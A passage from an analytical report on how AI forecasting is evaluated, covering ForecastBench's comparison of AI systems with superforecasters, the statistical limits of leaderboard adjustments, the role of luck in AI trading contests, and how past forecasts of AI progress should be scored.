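Ratios between scores shift too. In April, Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, reported in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that the best AI system's error on market questions was about 50% higher than the superforecasters'. With the August pool, the same two adjusted scores would have given about 33%.

The institute tested its adjustment on simulated tournaments in which it knew the true ranking. According to Dominus, the adjusted scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with that ranking, compared with 0.64 for raw Brier scores. The adjustment is clearly better than none, but a correlation of 0.91 over a whole field still leaves room for mistakes in ordering forecasters who rank close together, such as the AI systems and superforecasters in dispute.

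### Fifty days on the board

New entrants join the tournament board 50 days after their first forecasts. Bastani and colleagues say reliable estimates take about that long, based on an analysis of how quickly rankings settle. Dominus reports that in this analysis, rankings on market questions levelled off at a stability of around 0.8 to 0.9, and after 50 days, about 70% of the entrants in the top quarter stayed there.

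A forecaster's rank can also stay stable because of lucky timing, if the 50 days fall in a calm period that continues afterward. Only questions that resolve quickly count in the first weeks, so the early ranking is weak evidence of skill at long-range forecasting.

A separate preliminary board shows results on dataset questions alone, once at least 225 have resolved, which typically takes about ten days. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on this board. Good Judgment pointed out that only one still did by mid-April. The institute's analysis nevertheless suggests that early results on this board are robust. There were 17 submissions above the superforecasters by July.

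### The parity finding of July 2026

In July 2026 the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems on the tournament board were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. For each system, it tested the hypothesis that the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. The one-sided p-values were 0.41 for a system from Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

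A one-sided p-value of 0.14 corresponds to a gap of about 1.1 standard errors, and a p-value of 0.41 corresponds to about 0.2. As with the FutureEval scores, gaps this small don't show that the two sides are equal. For example, the 95% interval for the DeepMind system's gap extends to about 3 standard errors in the same direction.

Cassi's system was also the first AI system on the board to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The institute considers market questions a better test of judgement because many concern one-off events, whereas dataset questions reward looking up figures and past frequencies. Good Judgment replied that some market questions are really dataset questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Dominus found that half of all market questions had a price within 5 percentage points of 0 or 100%, so traders already considered their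 outcomes nearly certain.

Luck could easily have produced the lead on market questions. By August, Cassi's adjusted score was −0.0220 (95% interval −0.0403 to −0.0055), and the superforecasters' was −0.0173 (95% interval −0.0354 to −0.0016). The difference is 0.0047, with a standard error of about 0.012.

Cassi overtook the superforecasters on market questions on 29 June. That is exactly 50 days after 10 May, the date in the entry's name, so the system probably took the lead as soon as it was eligible. If so, its record at the time of the announcement covered less than ten weeks and included only questions that had resolved in that time, whereas the superforecasters' questions had had two years to resolve.

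The top score also depends on the number of entrants. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a superforecaster who warned in an earlier survey that, with enough evaluations, some system would eventually beat the human score by chance. Dominus counted 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions. The best score among that many entries will usually overstate the system's skill, but Cassi had also been among the leading systems earlier in the year, which makes pure luck less likely.

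### A human score from 2024

The institute cautioned in its announcement that it had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and that the statistical extrapolation grows less reliable with time. It added that rankings could shift as more questions resolve, and that the intervals overlapped so much that the results suggested parity more than an AI lead.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected mainly to the age of the human scores. It also argued that the test had never measured superforecasters at their best, since they worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. By Good Judgment's account, about eight people answered each question, while even its smallest commissions use at least 16, who can discuss and revise their forecasts. Developers have meanwhile had two years to study the templates for dataset questions. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer,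 but these are facts about the test's design, and the institute has confirmed the most important one, that newer models and superforecasters have no questions in common. Hatch quotes this confirmation in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*.

The human score also depends on fewer questions than the size of the benchmark suggests. Dominus found that 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved by August 2026, compared with 521 dataset questions. Each group makes up half of the overall score, so one market question counts as much as about nine dataset questions. If luck adds the same variance to each question's score, the 57 market questions contribute 90% of the variance in the superforecasters' overall score. That score is then about as precise as one based on 206 equally weighted questions, even though it uses 578.

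All 57 questions also share one forecast date, 21 July 2024. Any that concerned American politics depended on the November election, so the effective number of questions is probably smaller still. The bootstrap intervals above treat the questions as independent.

Other uses of the human round have the same weakness. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from the forecasting firm Vaticinus Research, measured how much a forecast improves on the market price when the two are combined. Over 25 rounds, the models the institute itself runs improved the log score by about 0.001. The superforecasters improved it by about 0.09, but on only one forecast date, in July 2024. The result held when the preprint scored both groups on the same questions. The preprint found that systems submitted by outside developers, such as Cassi's, did somewhat better than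 the institute's models, though it calls that evidence fragile.

The institute planned a new round of superforecasts for autumn 2026 as its main answer to the objections, but it doesn't appear to have published any results by early December. On 19 November, after talking to people at the institute, Alexander wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions. The article still cites the July announcement for ForecastBench.

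A new round would let the institute compare humans and current systems on the same questions without linking models, but it would still have only one forecast date. Good Judgment objects that it would merely restart the comparison at a later date, and wants a continuing competition in which people can update their forecasts. Hatch has invited AI companies to take part in such a competition, with the same questions, start time, information and scoring rules for all participants.

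### Entrants who copy the price

Many entrants could have improved their scores on market questions by staying closer to the market prices they were given. In 2025, Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its instructions. It gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. The same was true of several other models, which is one reason the leading model on market questions was not a newer one.

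Dominus calculated that an entrant who always submitted the price it was shown would have an index of 70.9 on market questions. Three quarters of the entries on the tournament board scored no better than that. Seeing the price raised the scores of the institute's own models by about 16 index points, far more than the difference between one generation of models and the next.

Dominus also reports that 442 of the 527 entries did significantly worse than "the price they were handed" and that none demonstrably beat it after a correction for the number of entries tested. The comparison is stricter than that description suggests because the adjusted scores use the price on the due date. That price included ten more days of news than the price in the instructions, and its Brier score was 0.0076 lower.

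The gap between the two prices also lets the evaluation window affect the ranking in another way. An entrant who copies the old price will have an adjusted score close to zero in a quiet fortnight, when the old price is nearly as good as the new one. In a turbulent fortnight, the old price may be badly out of date, and the same entrant will appear to have lost skill. Systems that search for live prices would avoid this penalty, but developers of outside submissions don't publish what information their systems used.

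### What the adjustment cannot remove

A difficulty adjustment assumes harder questions raise everyone's score by the same amount. Suppose a reference forecaster, such as the market, has a Brier score of 0.08 in a calm window and 0.20 in a volatile one. System A forecasts only in the calm window and scores 0.07. System B forecasts only in the volatile one and scores 0.18. Subtracting the reference score gives A −0.01 and B −0.02, so B ranks first. The table adds the scores each would have had in the window it missed.

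| | Calm window | Volatile window | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| A | 0.07 | 0.15 (not observed) | 0.11 |
| B | 0.10 (not observed) | 0.18 | 0.14 |

B ranks first even though A is better by 0.03 in both windows. The volatile window worsened the reference's score by 0.12 but would have worsened A's and B's by only 0.08 each. B therefore gets a bonus of 0.04 for being tested in that window, which is more than A's 0.03 advantage. More questions from the same windows would not correct the ranking and would make it look more certain.

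An adjustment that gives each forecaster a single ability number can't fit this table, because the reference beats B in the calm window and loses to B in the volatile one. The fixed-effects model would need an extra term for each combination of forecaster and window. If A has been tested in only one window, the data can't separate A's term for that window from A's lasting ability.

Real scores on ForecastBench show a similar pattern. Dominus found that when the market's squared error on a question rose by 1, the average entrant's rose by only 0.67. At that rate, an increase of 0.12 in the market's score would go with an increase of 0.08 in the entrants', as in the table.

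Part of that result may come from hedging rather than insight. If the market gives an event a 5% chance, an entrant gives it 15% and the event happens, the market's penalty is 0.90 and the entrant's is 0.72. An entrant who hedges towards 50% will therefore get a smaller penalty than the market whenever an outcome to which the market gave a low probability occurs, and will look skilled in a window with many such outcomes.

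Dominus also grouped questions by market price, which avoids selecting on outcomes because the price is known in advance. The average entrant did best relative to the market on questions priced closest to 50%. Its adjusted score on those questions was 0.035 better than on questions priced near 0 or 100%, a difference about twice the superforecasters' whole advantage over the market. For the 90 strongest entries, the difference was 0.013.

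This matters for the comparison with humans only if the humans' questions had an unusual mix of prices. Dominus reweighted the results to allow for the mix, and the superforecasters' adjusted score changed only from −0.0173 to −0.0179. The check covers one measurable difference between the two sets of questions, so it can't show how the same people would have done in 2026.

The size of the remaining error depends on τ, the variation in relative accuracy from window to window. If A and B are compared with the reference in different windows, the estimated difference between them includes two independent shifts, so its standard error can't fall below τ√2. With τ = 0.02, as in the earlier example, that minimum is 0.028. Nobody has published an estimate of τ for ForecastBench's leading entrants, but even a τ of 0.005 would make the minimum 0.007, which is larger than Cassi's lead of 0.0047.

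### Prophet Arena and scores by period

Prophet Arena, the prediction-market benchmark in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, adds 20 events a day. Every model gets the same news summary and market prices for an event, so score differences between models tested together can't come from better searching.

By October 2025, 1,367 events had resolved, containing 72,136 yes/no markets. Each event had about 53 markets on average, and many of them resolve for the same reason. For example, if one team wins the basketball championship, all the others have lost. The number of events is therefore a better guide to the sample size than the number of markets.

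According to the Vaticinus preprint, Prophet Arena also uses *item response theory*, a method from school testing, to give less weight to questions that the market has nearly settled. Budescu, Lewis and colleagues had earlier applied the method to the Good Judgment Project in *An IRT forecasting model*. Their model estimates how hard each question is and how well the question separates good forecasters from poor ones. Estimates of expertise from the project's first three years helped predict accuracy in the fourth, which suggests they measured something lasting. But the method normally gives each forecaster one level of ability, so it can't solve the problem of A and B.

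A simpler approach is to publish scores for each period. Li and colleagues did this for Polymarket questions from before and after the first half of 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 led on the earlier questions with a Brier score of 0.196, ahead of Claude Opus 4.1 with 0.211. On the later questions, Opus 4.1 led with 0.183, and Sonnet 4.5 had 0.186. The two models' intervals overlap in each period, and the Claude models may have seen the earlier outcomes in training, so this is weak evidence of a real change in order.

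The two Qwen models give a cleaner comparison because their training predates both question sets. The larger model was better by 0.033 on the earlier questions and by 0.024 on the later ones. An additive difficulty adjustment assumes that this gap stays constant. The change of 0.009 is small enough to be luck, so the assumption may hold well for these two models. But they belong to the same family, and the gap between models with different training or search tools could change more.

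### Have shocks reordered the leaderboards?

There are very few documented cases of a shock changing the order of an AI leaderboard. Three DeepMind models fell below the superforecasters in spring 2026, but Good Judgment attributes this to more questions resolving, not to any event. Crises did change the relative accuracy of professional economists, whose records cover decades, but ForecastBench has existed only since 2024, and developers have replaced most of its early entrants.

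When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures prices swung towards an end to the Federal Reserve's interest rate rises. Human superforecasters barely changed their forecasts, and they were right. Good Judgment argues that an AI system anchored to market prices would have followed the market. This is one episode, chosen afterwards by a company with a commercial interest, but it shows a weakness in the scoring. If the market overreacts and an entrant copies it, the market-based adjustment counts the entrant's error as question difficulty.

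The same article describes a backtest by the Financial Times on Federal Reserve decisions since November 2024, in which an AI system did about as well as the market and relied heavily on market-based trackers. Superforecasters did better before the September 2025 meeting by staying at 100% for a cut while the market was in the low 90s. Their Brier score was less than 0.01 better than the market's, but it would have been more than 0.1 worse if the Fed had not cut. About a dozen meetings are too few to show whether such confidence is justified.

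The Vaticinus preprint split each ForecastBench round's questions into random halves and found that Brier rankings in the two halves agreed closely, with a reliability of 0.87. Both halves had the same forecast date, so they shared any luck specific to that period, and their agreement doesn't show that the rankings would hold in another period. A better check would compare the same models' rankings in rounds before and after a shock. ForecastBench's public data make this possible for a few episodes, such as the market turmoil over American tariffs in April 2025, if enough of the same models took part both before and after.

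## Trading competitions between AI systems

Some contests rank AI systems by how much money they make instead of how accurate their probabilities are. Each system gets a real or simulated account and trades shares or prediction-market contracts for a few weeks or months. Profit depends on much more than forecasting, but it is an appealing measure because a system can't earn it for long by agreeing with prices that are already right.

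### What goes into a profit

A prediction-market contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If the contract costs 50 cents and the event has a 60% chance, buying it earns 10 cents on average. A trader who puts the chance at 55% and one who puts it at 95% will both buy. If they buy the same number of contracts, they make the same profit, although the 95% forecast is much worse.

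Bet size can matter more than the forecast. Suppose two traders each make 100 even-money bets in a row, knowing that each bet has a 60% chance of winning. One stakes 20% of their money each time and the other stakes 50%. If both win 60 bets, the typical number, the first ends up with 7.5 times their starting sum and the second loses 97% of theirs.

Profit tracks accuracy when traders size their bets by the *Kelly criterion*. Under this rule, a trader whose probability q is above the price m stakes the fraction (q − m)/(1 − m) of their money. They then have q/m times as much if the event happens and (1 − q)/(1 − m) times as much if it doesn't, so the logarithm of their wealth grows by exactly their log-score advantage over the market price. Contests don't generally require this rule, and traders who sell before the event resolves also gain or lose from price movements.

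When traders bet on the same event, its outcome can determine their whole ranking. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) compared traders by where they lived. In areas that voted less than 40% Republican in 2024, 33.7% of traders finished in profit, compared with 50.6% in areas that voted more than 60% Republican. The link between local vote and returns almost vanished once the study controlled for which party each trader had backed. If the other party had won, the traders from Democratic areas would probably have looked more skilled.

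### How long a record has to be

The *Sharpe ratio* compares a trader's return with its volatility:

Sharpe ratio = (average annual return − safe interest rate) / annual volatility.

A fund that returns 14% a year with a volatility of 10% has a Sharpe ratio of 1 when safe deposits pay 4%. Over T years, luck gives the average return a standard error of volatility/√T, so the t-statistic is roughly the Sharpe ratio times √T.

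| Annual Sharpe ratio | Record needed for t = 2 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 years |
| 1 | 4 years |
| 2 | 1 year |
| 3 | 5 months |
| 5 | 2 months |

In a 57-day contest, a trader needs a ratio above 5 to reach t = 2, and even having the required ratio doesn't guarantee that result. A trader whose true ratio is 1 has only about an even chance of reaching t = 2 in four years, and needs about eight years for an 80% chance. In *Leakage-Aware Benchmarking of LLM Forecasting*, Guan and Chen (2026) tested a small language model on 36 monthly investment decisions and got a ratio of 0.71, which gives a t-statistic of 1.2. They call their evidence underpowered.

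The formula also assumes fairly steady volatility, which fails for traders who usually win a little and occasionally lose a lot. Suppose someone pays 97 cents for contracts that have a 96% chance of paying $1. They lose a cent per contract on average, but have a 44% chance of winning all of their first twenty independent bets and showing a profit.

A high t-statistic shows only that a trader beat the safe rate, which anyone who holds shares through a long rally can do. Economists therefore run a regression that splits the return into the parts explained by the market and by common styles, such as holding fast-growing companies, and a remainder called *alpha*, which could reflect skill at choosing shares.

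### Ninety-one runs in three markets

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) applied this method to six language models from four developers. The models traded 56 large American companies in simulations of three periods: a rally from January to November 2026, the falling market of 2022, and the crash and rebound of 2020. Every fifth trading day, each model received prices and recent headlines and could buy or sell. The table shows average returns in the runs where Wang hid the companies' names and the dates.

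| | 2026 rally | 2022 fall | 2020 crash and rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +8.1% | +0.4% | +25.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +7.8% | −3.7% | +0.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +7.2% | −5.3% | +16.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +6.3% | −8.4% | +13.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +2.4% | +1.4% | +7.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6% | −1.6% | +10.6% |
| Fund tracking the S&P 500 | +12.1% | −18.6% | +17.2% |

Claude Haiku 5.5 came fifth in the rally and first in the falling market, where its portfolio barely moved with the market. GPT-5.6 Luna came second in the rally and last in 2020. All six models beat the index fund in 2022, mainly because they kept much of their money in cash.

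Some of the differences between models come from run-to-run luck. When two runs of the same model in the same period differed only in the random seed (the number that sets a run's random choices), they ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. That implies a standard deviation of about 4.6 points for a single run. If six equally good models each ran once with that much noise, the best and worst would finish about 12 points apart on average. The actual gap in 2026 was 8.7 points, though some models' results were averages of several runs. Running more seeds would reduce this noise but not period luck, because every run replays the same market.

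Market and style exposure accounted for 78% of the return in the median run. None of the 91 runs had a significant alpha, and the largest t-statistic was 1.79. This is weak evidence about any single run, because the standard error of alpha was typically 7.2% a year, so alpha would have needed to exceed about 14% to be significant. The average alpha over all runs, which is more informative, was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, so any skill at picking shares that the runs had in common was probably small.

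Wang also compared the models' 9,101 purchases and sales with random choices from the same industry on the same day. Trades made without skill would rank at the 50th percentile on average, and the models' trades ranked at the 54th. This kind of test provides hundreds of observations from each run instead of one final return.

In a separate experiment, Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep at least half its money in cash while trading a shorter list of shares and index funds. The instruction raised its return by 24.3 points in 2022, lowered it by 24.8 points in 2020, and made almost no difference on average across the three periods. By limiting the model's exposure to the market, that one sentence in its prompt would have moved it far up the table in a 2022 contest and far down in a 2020 one.

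### Ten short windows and one long one

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, tested models on the CSI 300, an index of 300 large Chinese companies. They chose ten windows of about 43 trading days to cover different conditions, from a 6.5% fall in the index to a 24.3% rise, and added one window of 548 trading days from January 2024 to April 2026. All ten models ran on the long window, but only a few ran on the short ones. The study therefore allows a partial comparison of three leading models across market conditions, but it can't show how the full ranking changed.

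| | Median return in the short windows | Return in the long window |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −1.4% | +61.3% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 | −4.1% | +61.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −1.4% | +58.8% |
| CSI 300 index | 0.0% | +36.9% |

Doubao was clearly last of the three in the short windows but nearly tied with the leader in the long one. All three trailed the index in the median short window but beat it by more than 20 points in the long one. The median does not reflect the two short windows in which the index rose by 12% and 24%, while the long window includes both rallies.

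Even 548 days were too few to show that the models beat cash. The highest Sharpe ratio among the ten models was 1.15, which gives a t-statistic of about 1.7.

Zhu and colleagues split the long-window returns into market, style and selection. Market and style together added between 47 and 71 points to every model's return. Selection added 0.2 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and reduced every other model's return, by as much as 77.8 points for Kimi K2.6. The four models that lost the most from selection also traded the most.

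The models rank in nearly the same order by selection as by return when both are averaged across seeds. The researchers conclude that the two orders are very different, with GPT-5.5 falling from second by return to sixth by selection, but they used the median for returns and the average for selection. GPT-5.5's average return was much lower than its median and ranked only fifth, so most of its fall comes from the change of statistic. Exposure explains why most of these models made money, and differences in selection explain most of their order.

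### Live contests

Models in a live trading contest can't have seen future prices, but the contest can't be repeated. In *LiveTradeBench*, Yu, Li and You (2025) had 21 models manage simulated money at live prices for 50 trading days from August to October 2025. Each model ran one portfolio of 15 US stocks and another of ten Polymarket questions.

Every model made money in shares, with returns between 1.8% and 6.3%, which suggests that a rising market produced much of the gains. GPT-4.1 had the best Sharpe ratio, 2.64, which would be excellent over a year but gives a t-statistic of only 1.2 over 50 days. The models' average return in shares would have been slightly higher if they had acted on two-day-old decisions, so the timing of their trades added little.

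Only four of the 21 models made money on Polymarket, and GPT-4.1 lost 34%. Models' results in the two markets were almost uncorrelated. Yu and colleagues infer that each market needs its own strategy, but luck would produce the same pattern, especially with only ten questions, several of them related.

*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models $10,000 each in real money to trade on Kalshi, an American prediction market, for 57 days from 12 January to 9 March 2026. The models also traded on Polymarket for the last four weeks.

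| | Settled bets won | Kalshi return by 14 February | Final Kalshi return | Polymarket return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | −7.2% | −16.0% | −0.1% |
| Grok 4.20 (test version) | 52% | −4.4% | −20.0% | −1.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | −11.9% | −20.5% | −0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 41% | −7.2% | −25.9% | −2.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29% | −25.3% | −30.5% | −1.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 15% | −26.8% | −30.8% | 0% (no trades) |

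GLM-4.7 finished first on Kalshi, although three other models won a larger share of their settled bets. That share is a poor measure of accuracy because it doesn't account for the price paid. Grok 4.1 Fast, which finished last on Kalshi, had the best result on Polymarket without making any trades there.

The final ranking also depended heavily on the closing date. By 6 February, Grok 4.20 had gained 15.5% and would have won easily if the contest had ended that day. On 11 February it lost 9% in about five hours when several related bets went wrong together. Its fall from peak to finish was more than twice the final gap between first and last place.

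Zhang and colleagues attribute the spread in returns to differences in accuracy and discipline, not to luck. But each model had only one account, so they couldn't measure how much a second run would have differed. Weather questions made up between 71% and 97% of each model's settled bets, so the contest mostly tested how well the models forecast one winter's weather in a few American cities. The evidence that all six models lost money on Kalshi is much stronger than the evidence for their ranking.

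### How many losers went unreported

In July 2026 Alexander relayed two claims from founders of AI forecasting companies. Preseen's system had reportedly turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. FutureSearch was reportedly beating the stock market by 25% with a *market-neutral* portfolio, which balances bets on rising and falling prices so that general market movements cancel out. Alexander acknowledged that the stock-market result could be luck but believed both claims.

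Founders with good results have more reason to mention them than founders with bad ones. Among ten market-neutral portfolios with no skill and a volatility of 16% a year, the best will on average beat the risk-free rate by 25 percentage points after one year. The FutureSearch figure is therefore little evidence of skill without the volatility, the length of the record and the number of similar attempts. The stock market is also the wrong benchmark for a market-neutral portfolio, since even cash beats the market whenever shares fall.

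Records of all participants show how common lucky winners are. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) followed 3,505 accounts that traded cryptocurrencies with real money for 21 days. All ran the same language model, with settings chosen by their owners. The median account ended with 49% of its stake, but 16.2% finished in profit, so more than 500 owners could truthfully have reported success.

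In a second group of trading systems from the same developer, identical set-ups were started 15 minutes apart, and in one case one lost $88 while the other gained $21. The systems' ranking in one period was almost unrelated to their ranking in the next.

Human-run and automated accounts on Polymarket show a similar imbalance. In *Beyond Profit Rankings*, Jia and Sun (2026) counted 1.54 million accounts active in 2026, of which 68.7% had lost money. The top 1% took 89.2% of all profits.

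Luck is a less convincing explanation for the Kalshi claim. As in the sceptic's betting game described earlier, the chance of ever multiplying a stake by k at fair prices is at most 1 in k. Turning $35 into $2 million is a 57,000-fold gain. If 300 companies had each tried once without any skill, the chance that any of them succeeded would be at most about 0.5%.

That calculation assumes a single stake. A founder who lost a hundred stakes of $35 before the successful one would have lost only $3,500, but the limit would rise from 1 in 57,000 to about 1 in 570. If the account grew steadily, half of its doublings would have happened while it held less than about $8,400, when it could profit from price errors too small to interest larger traders.

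A trader can have a real advantage without making better forecasts. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) studied Polymarket accounts that bet on when events would happen. The consistently profitable ones mostly posted offers and waited for others to accept them, and their trades didn't help predict events once current prices were taken into account.

The benchmarks tested general-purpose models with standard instructions, so they don't refute the founders' claims. Wang notes that a system built around its own data or a proven signal could do better.

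### What would make a record persuasive

A persuasive record would start with a list of every account, published before trading begins, so that nobody can drop the losers. It would include all deposits and run long enough to account for the number of competitors. With 300 competitors, the Bonferroni correction described earlier requires a t-statistic of about 3.6. A system with a true Sharpe ratio of 2 typically reaches that in a little over three years, and one with a ratio of 4 in about ten months.

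The profit should also come from many unrelated events. Jia and Sun used simulated money to test a strategy of copying successful Polymarket traders, and made $44 on 283 purchases. One cryptocurrency trade earned $56, so the rest lost $12 overall. In their simulations, between 12.5% and 39.4% of the accounts identified as skilled had no skill when the test treated related events as independent, compared with about 0.5% when it allowed for the relationships.

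*Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) describes a test that removes some of the other influences on profit. The analyst keeps a trader's events, bet sizes and timing, but chooses the direction of each bet at random, and repeats this many times. If the real profit is far above the profits from the random bets, the trader was unusually good at picking sides. Bets on the same event should change direction together, or the test will underestimate how much luck can affect profit. The test can't distinguish good judgement from inside information.

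*Whether Is Not When* found significant profits from timing in 7.8% of 13,241 accounts, but estimates that only 1.4% to 3.8% of accounts had real skill, so at least half of those that passed the test were probably lucky. A further check is whether the advantage lasts. Of the accounts selected on the first half of the record, 22.5% had significant profits from timing in the second half, compared with 9.0% of the others.

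The best evidence for a claim about forecasting would be the forecasts themselves. If a company published its probability and the market price before each trade, outsiders could score its accuracy directly, regardless of how much it staked.

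## Forecasts about AI progress

Forecasts about AI now have a track record covering test scores, company revenues and unsolved mathematical problems. This record contains less evidence than the number of questions suggests, because most of the answers depend on how fast AI improves, and there is only one history of AI progress to check forecasts against.

### Twenty questions with one answer

Suppose forecaster A gives fast AI progress a 30% chance and forecaster B gives it 10%. A tournament has twenty questions, which all resolve yes if progress is fast and no if it is slow. If progress turns out to be fast, A gave the correct answer to each question three times the probability that B did. The first answer determines the other nineteen, so the evidence favours A by only 3 to 1. Treating the questions as independent would mean multiplying the twenty ratios together, which gives odds of 3²⁰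 to 1, or about 3.5 billion to 1, in A's favour.

An observer who first thought A's and B's figures equally likely to be right should now give A's a 75% probability. Slow progress would have favoured B's by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3 to 1.

Real questions depend only partly on the pace of AI progress. Suppose each question has a 90% chance of resolving yes if progress is fast and a 20% chance if it is slow. A then forecasts 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 41% on every question, and B forecasts 27%. The table shows the odds in A's favour after a run of yes answers.

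| Yes answers in a row | Odds if counted as independent | Correct odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 2.3 to 1 | 2.3 to 1 |
| 3 | 3.5 to 1 | 2.8 to 1 |
| 5 | 8 to 1 | 2.99 to 1 |
| 20 | 4,250 to 1 | 3 to 1 |

The correct odds use the probability each forecaster would have given after learning the earlier answers. After three yes answers, A would be 98% sure that progress is fast and B would be 91% sure, so they would hardly disagree about the fourth question.

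Two questions count as separate evidence if learning the answer to one would leave both forecasters' probabilities for the other unchanged. Questions about scores on different AI tests usually don't meet this condition, because a better model tends to do better on all of them. Asking which of two tests will improve more comes closer to meeting it, because the overall pace of progress mostly affects both tests alike. Forecasts for a later year can also add evidence if the forecasters make them after seeing the earlier year's results and the pace could still change.

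### Early forecasts and the 2022 tournament

Early forecasts erred in both directions. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* reports that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of publications. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looks back, some six years later, at a survey in which 352 AI scientists predicted 32 milestones, and judges the forecasts about right.

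In 2021, the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasts of four benchmark scores for mid-2022. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the forecasters expected about 13% and the best model scored about 50%. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, they expected 57% and the result was 67.5%. The score on a video-recognition benchmark was slightly higher than forecast. On a test of whether models can resist images altered to fool them, the forecasters expected 70% and the result was 67%.

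The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in fields such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons, whose forecasts can be compared by group. By September 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

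| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. If the four questions were independent, the evidence would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four depend on how quickly language models improved between 2022 and 2025, so the correct ratio is probably closer to the ratio for a single question, which is between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

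On the climate questions, by contrast, superforecasters were more accurate than experts. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Experts also overestimated the capture of carbon dioxide from the air by more than superforecasters did. These results show that the superforecasters' more cautious view of technology made them less accurate on AI but more accurate on climate. The climate experts and AI experts were specialists in different fields, so this isn't evidence that any one person always predicts fast progress.

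Across all 38 questions, neither group was reliably more accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was not significant, at 0.18 standard deviations. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Short-run accuracy was not associated with any particular view of the long-run risks.

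### The forecasts for 2025

At the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website about AI trends, began asking people to forecast AI progress in 2025. Most of the 421 respondents worked or studied in AI, and half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. The table gives results from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
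|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
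| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Respondents underestimated AI's hacking ability and revenue, overestimated its software ability and public concern about it, and were almost exactly right on two other tests. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 were slightly less accurate than those who expected it later, but the difference was not significant.

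The timing of a response also mattered, because OpenAI announced its o3 model during the survey. The model raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, so anyone who answered afterwards had a much easier question.

Staff of the AI Futures Project, a group known for expecting fast progress, did well in this survey. The group's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* lists three who shared their names, with Jonas Vollmer 10th of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. Three random entrants would all finish in the top tenth in about one survey in a thousand. But colleagues with similar views are more like one entrant than three, and one random entrant would finish there in one survey in ten.

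The group's best-known forecast is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario in which AI automates its own research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median dates were later, so they thought events would probably happen later than in the scenario.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated in February that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In July they raised this to about 75%. The February figure would also have been 75% if they had given equal weight to every prediction instead of every category. The predictions were too low for OpenAI's revenue, which reached about $20 billion instead of $18 billion, and too high for the SWE-bench score, which rose by only 2.5 points by mid-2025 instead of 13.

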